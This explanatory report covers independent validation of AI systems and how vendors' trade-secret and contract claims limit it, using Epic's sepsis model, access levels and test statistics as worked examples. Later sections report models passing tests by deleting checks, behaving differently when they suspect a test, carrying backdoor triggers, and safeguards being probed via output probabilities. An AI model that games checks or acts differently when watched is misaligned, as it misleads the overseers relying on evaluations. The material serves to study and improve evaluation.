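# Independent validation of AI systems before deployment, and how vendors' intellectual-property claims limit it

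## What independent validation is and what vendors may keep secret

Independent validation of an AI system means that someone other than its maker checks, with evidence, whether the system does what the maker claims for a stated use. Hospitals may want it for software that flags sick patients, employers for software that ranks applicants, and governments for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The person checking usually needs material from the maker, such as the model, its training data, or the results of the maker's own tests. Makers often treat all of this as secret, for commercial reasons that the law partly recognises, and the check then covers less than a buyer or the public may assume.

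### A sepsis alarm and who knows what about it

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record. It produces a new score every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score is above a set threshold. A second version followed in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, by Epic's own count, it had reached 731 hospitals by August 2025. Epic is the vendor, and each hospital is a deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system on real cases.

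Epic knows how it built the model, whose records it used, and how the model performed in Epic's own tests. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that customers can get full details of the development strategy. The public has less information. Wong and colleagues, for example, cited a Microsoft Teams meeting as their source for Epic's accuracy figures on the second version. US rules require health-software vendors to supply predictive tools with a "model card", which the California Attorney General (2026) likened to a nutrition label. But in a proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the federal health-technology office (ONC) would remove that requirement.

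The hospital has records of what happened to its own patients, which Epic lacks. Epic advises customers to disregard scores from the first hour of care if no blood count has come back, because those scores were erratic in its internal tests. Measuring the effect of this advice at the University of Michigan required the university's own records. In 30% of the sepsis cases there, sepsis began within that first hour and without a blood count, so those patients had no usable score beforehand.

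Patients know the least about the AI used in their care. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 review of another medical field, reports that they rarely learn when AI contributed to a finding. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* states that, since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given patients the right to know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. That rule does not seem to cover a score that only staff see. Italian law goes further and requires disclosure whenever clinicians use AI in a patient's care.

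An evaluator, the outside person or body that does the testing, has to combine the vendor's knowledge with the hospital's. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for the first version in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the model's scores over 38,455 hospital stays with records of which patients developed sepsis. It measured the model's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it sent alerts on 18% of all stays.

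Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains, while the researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores recorded after treatment began. Epic replied, in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, that the Michigan definition "casts a wide net" and so produces more false positives. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, objected that the vendor alone decides what goes into the "confidential information sheet" on which customers rely, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Other hospitals' results have since been closer to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three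 independent studies and got 0.65, though results varied widely between sites.

The second version did better. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, which supports Epic's claim of 0.83 to 0.86. But a ward can learn little from the AUROC about how often its alerts will be right. In a thousand of the study's Michigan hospital visits, about 41 involve sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of these, the model flags 25 of them, along with 163 (17%) of the other 959 visits. So 25 of the 188 alerts are right, or about 13%. The share was between 20% and 26% at the other three systems. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected.

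### Validation, audit and evaluation

Those alert figures show why the definition of validation includes "for a stated use". Epic's AUROC supports the claim that the model ranks patients well, but showing that the alerts are worth a nurse's time requires other evidence. That evidence depends on the use context, meaning the people, data, staff, settings and workflow in which the system operates.

An audit is broader than validation. It is a structured check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and may include validation. *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing* (Cen and Alur) lists other purposes, including legal compliance, finding weak points that an attacker could exploit, and monitoring after release. "Evaluation" is the loosest of these terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system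 or the organisation running it, and uses "verification" only for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. A benchmark score on its own is therefore an evaluation, and becomes evidence for a validation when someone assesses it against a claim and a use.

The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" come from older industries. In a first-party check, the vendor examines its own product. In a second-party check, the customer examines what it is buying, and in a third-party check, the examiner is neither the vendor nor the customer. Writers on AI do not keep to these definitions. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, reserve "third-party" for auditors who work without the company's knowledge or approval, and call auditors the company hires "external".

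Validation involves a trade-off between access and independence. A company's own auditors can question the engineers directly and, as Farley and Lansang point out, raise little fear of leaks, but outsiders cannot tell what they chose not to test. Uninvited researchers are independent of the company but see only what the public product reveals, and the company can shut them out. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising, citing its terms of service. Hired auditors get more access than uninvited researchers, but the client decides whether to hire them again. The sepsis studies fit none of these categories well. Most of the researchers behind them work at health systems that already had Epic's software, so the studies were in effect second-party checks that the customers chose to publish.

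### Before deployment and in use

A check before deployment helps a buyer decide whether to switch a system on. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently for more than five months in 2024. The model scored every adult patient, but the staff treating them never saw the scores. Over 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis that the hospital had used to train the model, and 0.94 and 0.85 on two other official definitions. Since nobody acted on the scores, these figures reflect only the model's performance. A silent run lacks only the staff's response, while a controlled test, which uses inputs and settings chosen in advance and takes place away from the use context, also lacks real patients and real data.

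Validation after deployment checks whether a system still performs and how it affects the people around it. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later found that the model sent alerts on 9% of patients a day three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after, at the same threshold. The number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients, a change that no test in 2019 could have found. The study did not measure whether the alerts were right, and the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker.

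Testing a sepsis model while clinicians are using it can overstate its accuracy. The common research definition of sepsis depends partly on whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that this may have inflated the accuracy they found, though sepsis rates at their hospitals did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. The silent run at Mass General Brigham avoids this problem but does not show how staff respond to alerts.

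Validation findings about general-purpose models go out of date faster, because developers keep changing both the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about such a system can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides the access a vendor may give an evaluator into four kinds.

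An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer that advertises the fairest possible rates, set by its own AI. An auditor submits a batch of test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes.

Grey-box access also reveals some of the system's workings, such as the probabilities behind each output or a model's written reasoning. Someone trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards can use the probabilities to see whether rewording a request brings it closer to working, even when the refusals all look alike.

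White-box access lets an evaluator examine the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input). The evaluator can also train the model a little further to check for harmful abilities that ordinary requests did not reveal.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: source code, training data, internal test results, logs and staff. In the insurance story, the auditor uses this access to find the explanation, which is that the system relied on old records from a time when the disadvantaged districts had unusually many young drivers and so more reported accidents.

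Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model itself, so an evaluator may have all of a model's weights and never have seen its training data. The hospitals in the sepsis studies had a mixture of access. They saw the scores and could read Epic's documentation. Mass General Brigham also trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own patient visits, but Epic fixed the model's architecture and inputs.

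How much each kind of access helps depends on the question. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that, leaving cost aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Vendors have reason to worry about this, because the files that would settle an evaluator's doubts are often the ones a competitor would most like to have.

### What patents, copyright, secrecy and contracts protect

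A patent protects an invention, generally for 20 years from the application, even against people who arrive at the same idea on their own. In return, the owner must publish a description detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. A vendor may therefore use a patent to restrict who can build or run a copy of a system, but can hide little with it from an evaluator who wants to understand the system.

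Copyright protects expression, such as the text of source code or a manual, and sometimes the selection and arrangement of a dataset. It does not protect the method that the code carries out, and whether it covers model weights is unsettled. It affects evaluators when they need to copy something. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, lists copyright claims among the legal risks to researchers, along with claims for breach of contract and for bypassing controls that prevent outsiders from viewing a system.

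A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secret protection requires no registration and has no expiry date. It can also cover things that patents and copyright protect weakly or not at all, such as model weights, the composition of training data, abandoned designs and poor test results.

Contractual confidentiality covers whatever the parties agree to keep confidential, even if it would not qualify as a trade secret, and binds only those parties. It can be the most restrictive of the four. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the auditing firm ORCAA to examine one of its products. Farley and Lansang recount that a nondisclosure agreement covered the full findings, and that ORCAA could not answer critics who called the audit misleadingly narrow.

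Trade secrecy is usually the form of intellectual property that most limits validation. A patented method is already public, and a work stays under copyright however many people read it, but a trade secret can lose its protection when it is disclosed. If a vendor gives its training data to an evaluator who has no duty to keep it confidential, a court may later find that the vendor did not take reasonable steps to protect the secret, and the vendor then loses protection against everyone. Each disclosure to an evaluator therefore needs confidentiality terms, and a vendor that asks for them is not necessarily stalling. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which Cen and Alur quote, similarly requires the authorities and testing bodies that apply the Act to protect trade secrets, "including source code". Auditors may have secrets too, and Farley and Lansang expect them to guard their testing methods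 from rival auditors.

Trade-secret law generally forbids taking a secret by improper means, but it permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying a lawfully obtained copy. An evaluator who infers how a model behaves from thousands of queries to a product the hospital has bought would normally not violate trade-secret law. However, the purchase contract or licence can forbid reverse engineering or certain kinds of testing, and a deployer that signed it may have given up freedoms that trade-secret law allows. How far courts enforce such clauses varies from place to place.

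If Epic had kept its definition of sepsis secret, the Michigan researchers could still have computed their result of 0.63, because they held the scores and the patient records. The gap between their result and Epic's figures would have been just as clear, but they could not have told whether it came from a weak model or from different definitions of sepsis. A hospital deciding whether to keep the alerts on would want to know which. Secrecy claims often block only part of a test in this way, which limits what can be learned from the rest.

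## Deciding what the validation must show about real use

Whether a missing file matters depends on what the test has to show. "The sepsis model is accurate" is too vague to test. A hospital could test the claim that, on its own wards over the next six months, at least one alert in five will be for a patient with sepsis whom no doctor has started treating. That claim can turn out to be false, and an evaluator can use it to work out which records to request.

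### What a scope should settle

The scope of a validation is a written statement of what the test covers. It needs seven entries, which the table fills in for an imaginary hospital considering whether to switch on a sepsis alert.

| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement under test and the decision that hangs on it | Alerts come early enough to change treatment; the hospital will switch them on if so |
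| Version and settings | The exact model, any local training, the alert threshold | Version 2, trained on the hospital's own 2023 records, threshold of 20 |
| System boundary | The model alone, or the model with its interface, thresholds and staff | Score, threshold, alert screen and the nurses who respond |
| Population | Which cases count | Adults admitted to a ward, without those the emergency department sends home |
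| Measure of success | What counts as a correct result, and the pass mark | 60% of sepsis cases flagged before the first antibiotic order; 20% of alerts right |
| Period | The dates of the data, and when the finding lapses | January to June; repeat after any update |
| Exclusions | What the result will not cover | Children, other hospitals, effects on death rates |

The buyer and the evaluator should agree on all seven entries before anyone sees a result, because changing any of them afterwards could improve a disappointing figure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls this preregistration and counts it as best practice.

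The silent run at Mass General Brigham shows how much a model's results can change with the definition of sepsis. Across the same 198,494 visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under the definition common in research, 3,881 under the one for public-health surveillance and 2,366 under the one based on Medicare's quality rules. The model ranked patients best under the Medicare definition, but its alerts were right most often under the research definition, partly because that definition counts more patients as septic.

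The choice of population changed the result even more. In 68% of the visits, the emergency department treated the patient and sent them home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, so they are easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among the 43,247 visits in which the emergency department admitted the patient, the AUROC on the research definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all visits. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants the alert mainly for patients it admits.

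For general-purpose models, "version and settings" includes the provider, how much reasoning the model may do before answering, and whether its safeguards were on. The International Network's guidance asks evaluators to record all three. The Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one stores the weights at lower precision to save money.

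Validators can easily define the system too narrowly. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that a deployed system usually contains several models within a chain of data collection, software and human decisions, and that failures can start anywhere in that chain. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, define the system about as broadly as anyone. Their method includes interviewing an organisation's leaders, the developers, the staff who use the system and the people it affects. They tried it on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. These trials are some evidence that the method is workable, but the researchers did not try to show that a well-run process leads to better results for the people affected.

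People can also disagree about the measure of success after the fact, when the disagreement is much harder to settle. COMPAS is a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because its rate of false alarms was higher for Black defendants. Its developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in every group. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, the two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data because nobody had fixed the measure of success in advance.

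A validation should state what it did not establish as carefully as what it claims. METR (2026), an organisation that tests general-purpose models, described its pre-release check of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as preliminary. It accessed the model through an ordinary programming interface and gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR said the tasks were not hard enough to find the model's upper limit. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic. Readers who know this can treat the conclusion as an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

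An audit may cover a system only when people use it "within reason", but, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, somebody then has to say what is reasonable. A vendor and a hospital could both accept the phrase and later disagree about whether it covers a tired doctor's shortcut.

### Rare cases and false alarms

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of other cases it leaves alone. If both are 90% and an evaluator tests the detector on 500 real cases and 500 others, the detector catches 450 of the real cases and raises 50 false alarms, so 90% of its 500 alarms are right.

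Now suppose that only 2% of cases in real use are positive. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 are positive and the detector catches 18. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 980, which makes 98. Of 116 alarms, 18 are right, or about 15.5%. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $p$ of positive cases,

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

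The detector is the same in both cases. For half its alarms to be correct at 2% prevalence, with the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.2%.

An evaluator may have a good reason to build a test set of half positive and half negative cases, since a random sample of 1,000 cases would include only about 20 positives, too few to measure sensitivity well. But it is a mistake to quote the 90% as if it described performance on the ward. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, lists dataset balance and sepsis prevalence among the factors that strongly influence reported performance.

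In the 2021 validation of Epic's model, for example, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83% at the hospital's threshold, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, and 12% of alerts were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 66% of alerts would have been right on a test set with equal numbers of septic and other patients.

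A buyer that knows its own rate of cases can use the formula to convert a vendor's test result into an estimate for its own wards. The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same on those wards, but they may differ. In the data from Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC on the research definition was 0.95 among emergency patients whom triage nurses rated less urgent and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care. Sepsis is harder to detect among patients who are all very ill. If the vendor tested on clear-cut cases, the estimate will be too high.

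### What a run of clean tests proves

Buyers also hear claims such as "we ran 300 tests and it never failed". If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent tests without a failure would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it even smaller. The tests therefore put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit after $n$ tests without a failure is roughly $3/n$. This comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

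If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. A single failure in those 300 tests would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Even a 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000 uses, the evaluator needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

When a test run has no failures, the upper limit on the system's likely failure rate is calculated by assuming that the cases are independent. The International Network recommends repeated trials because a model's answers vary, but repetition measures that variation and adds no new situations. If an evaluator runs 30 prompts ten times each and the model handles each prompt the same way every time, the 300 results contain no more information than 30, and the limit is about 9.5%. The guidance also warns against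 adjusting a test on the same cases that supply the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. A run with no failures on 300 cases already used to correct the system's errors doesn't establish any such limit.

Failures can also go unnoticed. Models sometimes pass a test by a shortcut, such as finding the answers online or deleting a check they would have failed, and an automatic grader may record a success. If the grader catches only half of all failures, 300 tests with no recorded failures put the upper limit on the failure rate near 2%, instead of 1%, at 95% confidence.

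The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose all 300 tests were in English and 5% of real users write in other languages. If the model failed all of those users, its overall failure rate could be almost 6% even though it passed every test. More English tests would not reveal these failures, so the scope should define the population before anyone decides how many tests to run.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, 2018 to 2026

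*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a University of Michigan study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, tested the first version of Epic's model on past records of 27,697 adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019. Its definition of sepsis combined federal surveillance criteria with billing codes supported by signs of inflammation and organ failure. The study found an AUROC of 0.63, against Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. It also compared the model with the hospital's own doctors, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know.

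The model flagged 843 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, and all 843 count toward its sensitivity. In 660 of them, the patient received timely antibiotics, so an alert might have brought treatment forward in only the other 183, or 7% of all stays with sepsis.

In the statement Fierce Healthcare quotes, Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It said Michigan's threshold was relatively low and would suit a rapid-response team, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false positives. This is a fair point about the alerts, although Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic suggested. But the choice of threshold does not explain the AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of cases that Michigan's missed.

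Epic also denied that the model was secret, since administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. An editorial published with the study raised the concern that hospitals might be unable to validate future, more complicated models locally. Epic's second version is more complicated, with a large set of decision trees in place of a single weighted formula, but hospitals have still validated it using its scores and their own records.

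Outside validations of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of the variation came from differences between hospitals. A study of more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022 found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Michigan Medicine and the University of Michigan IHPI, a health-policy institute, both summarised the study under the title *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

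In the four-system study of the second version, the new model sent the alerts while the old one scored the same patients in the background. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one performed better at every site and every threshold. Wong and colleagues suggest that one weakness of the old version was its use of antibiotics as an input. A score that rises after a doctor prescribes antibiotics partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

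An alert is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis, so both recent studies repeated their analysis using only the scores from before doctors acted. At the four health systems, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first relevant order. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC fell more, from 0.89 to 0.75, when Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Under the same definition of sepsis, there was no similar drop when the cutoff was the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. The size of the benefit therefore depends on which order is treated as the sign that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

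The number of alerts staff would have to check to find one case of sepsis also depends on the time window. At the four systems, it is 4 to 8 if any sepsis later in the stay counts as a success, but 21 to 35 if the sepsis has to begin within 12 hours. The first range suits a hospital that wants to use the alerts to keep a watchlist, and the second suits one that wants to use them to send a nurse to the bedside.

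Neither study measured whether the second version saves lives. Its better results also don't apply to organisations still using the first version. In August 2025 there were more than 100 of them, compared with 95 using the second.

### Staff who ignore alerts or trust them too much

Suppose a model flags 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on half of those alerts. Only 30% of patients with sepsis then benefit, and testing the model alone would not reveal this. Staff who see many false alarms tend to stop responding, a problem known as alert fatigue. At Michigan, even a nurse who looked only at each patient's first alert would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to the university. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a few hours. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but only a small share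 of the remaining alerts were correct.

The opposite problem is automation bias, in which people accept a system's output without enough checking. With a sepsis alert, part of the danger is that a nurse may relax because no alert has come. When the second version did not flag a patient at Michigan, that patient was free of sepsis 98% of the time, but about 96% of all visits in the analysis were free of sepsis anyway. The absence of an alert therefore adds very little information, and at that threshold the model misses four cases in ten.

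Evaluators have few ready-made tools for testing AI systems in real use. Vadlamani and colleagues say that no good benchmarks exist for how people and AI systems work together. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, from a group that builds software for private data analysis, compares tests of a model alone with the early laboratory stage of a drug trial. The late stage measures whether people who take the drug in ordinary life are better off. For AI, even full access to the model would not show whether people are better off, but a trial run by the hospital buying the system could, since the hospital holds the patients' records.

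### Updates after the test

A validation applies to the version the evaluator tested. For Epic's second version, the version number alone does not identify the model, because every hospital in the two recent studies first trained it on its own patients. The four-system study therefore could not show how well the model works without local training, so a hospital that skips this step cannot rely on its results. At Mass General Brigham, the researchers kept the version, training settings and calibration unchanged, so their figures describe one system.

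Buyers of general-purpose models often cannot prevent changes to the system. A provider may change its configuration without the buyer noticing, and the change may not show in average scores. The International Network advises evaluators to run a small set of questions first, compare the answers with published results and investigate any large discrepancy. A deployer could rerun such a set every month, which would detect a broad decline but probably not a change that affects only rare cases.

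Repairs cause the same difficulty. When an audit finds a fault in a system already in use, the developer has to correct it quickly, often without retraining the whole model. Nobody has then tested the repaired system in full. The scope of a validation can allow for this by listing the changes that make a finding invalid, such as a new version, a new threshold or further training.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

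General-purpose models can recognise signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or an oddly convenient temptation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, then 300 tests without a failure show only how it behaves when it suspects one. The rule of three cannot correct for this, because it assumes that the tests are representative of real use. Suspicion alone does not show that the model behaved better, because a model may note that a scenario looks artificial and still do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published principles for Claude.

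Anthropic has tried to distinguish a model's suspicion that it is being tested from the effects of that suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal state appeared to represent the situation as a test and to influence a real choice as a result. The figure for Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, in direction or size. The objection is strong because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test makes its safety results look too good, while one that plays along with an obviously fictional scenario could make them look too bad.

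An evaluator can partly check whether a model behaves differently under test by running matched cases with and without the signs of a test and comparing the results. The International Network asks evaluators to report any suspicion of being tested that a model voices and to discuss how it may affect the result, but notes that a model may be aware of the test without saying so. Anthropic's 43% came from tools that read the model's internal activations, so an outside evaluator with only black-box access could not have produced or checked it. Monitoring a model in real use avoids the artificial setting, but is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's own pre-release testing, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

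## Working out how much access the question needs

The access an evaluator should ask for depends on the question. Hospitals could validate Epic's sepsis model from its scores and their own patients' records, but checking Anthropic's figures on evaluation awareness requires reading the model's activations. Researchers disagree about how many questions black-box access can settle.

### The dispute over black-box access

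In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and argue that black-box tests are too weak for a rigorous audit.

An AI system can receive so many different inputs that evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss rare failures. For instance, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as an odd phrase that changes its behaviour. An evaluator who never types the phrase will never see the change. Black-box access also prevents evaluators from testing a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they cannot tell whether the model has learned to refuse or a filter has blocked the request,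 and the difference matters once somebody finds a way around the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

With white-box access, the evaluator can compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output, and use them to guide the search for failures instead of relying on trial and error. The evaluator can also check whether the model's activations contain particular information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. Black-box tests can at best show that it did not pander in the conversations tested. The evaluator would have stronger evidence if the activations contained no information about whether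 the user was conservative or liberal, because the model could not then tailor its answers to the user's politics. However, the tools for reading activations are imperfect and may miss information that is there.

Evaluators without white-box access can get part of this advantage. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using openly available models, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues reviewed such techniques but did not measure how many faults auditors find with each kind of access.

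*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur, examines what an evaluator could conclude from the training data alone, the training procedure alone, or the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights). None of these would establish how the product behaves, because two models trained on the same data can still differ in accuracy and fairness. Only the finished model gives direct evidence of its behavior, so Cen and Alur set the minimum at black-box access, the weakest form of access to the finished model. Black-box access also lets an evaluator run the same test on competing products, repeat it after an update and try cases that have not yet arisen, all without seeing the vendor's code or data.

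Further access, such as to a ranking formula or an outline of the code, can explain a system's behaviour and show whether its makers were careful, but an evaluator still has to run the system to learn how it treats a particular case. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and an auditor who had read the formula might have raised it earlier. When X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders could see that about half of a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow. Revealing this kind of information can also harm a vendor commercially. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product.

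One of the paper's arguments goes too far. It contrasts AI systems with human recruiters, who can hide their real preferences from an auditor, and states that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the developer alters the answers before they reach the evaluator, or if the model behaves differently on inputs that look like a test.

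The disagreement is mostly about the default level of access. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests alone can be inefficient or ineffective, but want the evaluator to work out what each further item of access would add. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the evaluator starts from a presumption, such as "this system complies with the law", and sets a tolerable rate of wrong verdicts. The evaluator asks for more access if the available evidence could not overturn the presumption at that error rate. Thin evidence favours the vendor if the system is presumed to comply, whereas a presumption of non-compliance gives the vendor a reason to grant more access, because thin evidence then counts against it.

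### An experiment with simulated auditors

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to stand in for the auditor, and varied three resources.

The first resource was access to the model. At the lowest level, a probe received only the model's final output. The next level added the raw score or the word probabilities behind that output. Further levels added the activations of the model's hidden layers, the successive stages between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The second resource was data, meaning the number of queries to the model or, for language models, of transcripts. The third was computing power, which Goyal and colleagues measured by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They ran every combination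 64 times, with fresh random choices, and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If a few queries with deep access work as well as many queries with shallow access, an auditor can trade depth of access against number of queries.

The experiment's design limits all the results. A probe cannot follow up a suspicious answer as a human auditor would. The researchers trained the probes on examples for which they already knew the truth, which real auditors often lack. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound. The experiment did not cover access to weights, training data or company documents.

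### Fairness gaps and the number of queries

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, each with only five inputs, and allowed the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries cut the probe's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points once the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3. The small gain from deeper access makes sense, because a fairness gap depends only on a model's outputs, which anyone with black-box access can collect.

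The largest test in this experiment had 50 queries per group, which is very few for an auditor who simply counts results. If an evaluator sends $n$ queries for each group, and the two groups' true rates of favourable results are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference. When both rates are near 50%, it simplifies to $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. With 100 queries per group, the standard error is 0.071 and the margin is about ±14 points. With 2,500 per group, these fall to 0.014 and about ±3 points. At the experiment's maximum of 50 per group, a plain count would have a margin of about ±20 points.

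Suppose a hiring tool advances 50% of the men and 45% of the women in a test, and the rules allow a gap of up to 10 points. With 100 queries per group, the true gap could be anything from 9 points in the women's favour to 19 in the men's, so the tool would pass only if the regulator presumes compliance. With 2,500 queries per group, the gap lies between about 2 and 8 points in the men's favour, and the tool passes whichever presumption the regulator uses. Narrowing the margin to ±1 point would take about 19,200 queries per group.

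The margin of error depends mostly on the smaller group, so with 2,500 men and only 100 women it is still ±10 points. Auditors who rely on past records often have too few people in one group. New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* examines, exclude applicants whose race or sex the employer inferred because they did not report it. An evaluator who can query the tool can enlarge the smaller group with test applications, if they resemble real ones. Submitting each application twice and changing only the sex takes fewer queries, but it tests only whether the tool reacts to that label. It would not detect a penalty for career breaks, which more women than men have.

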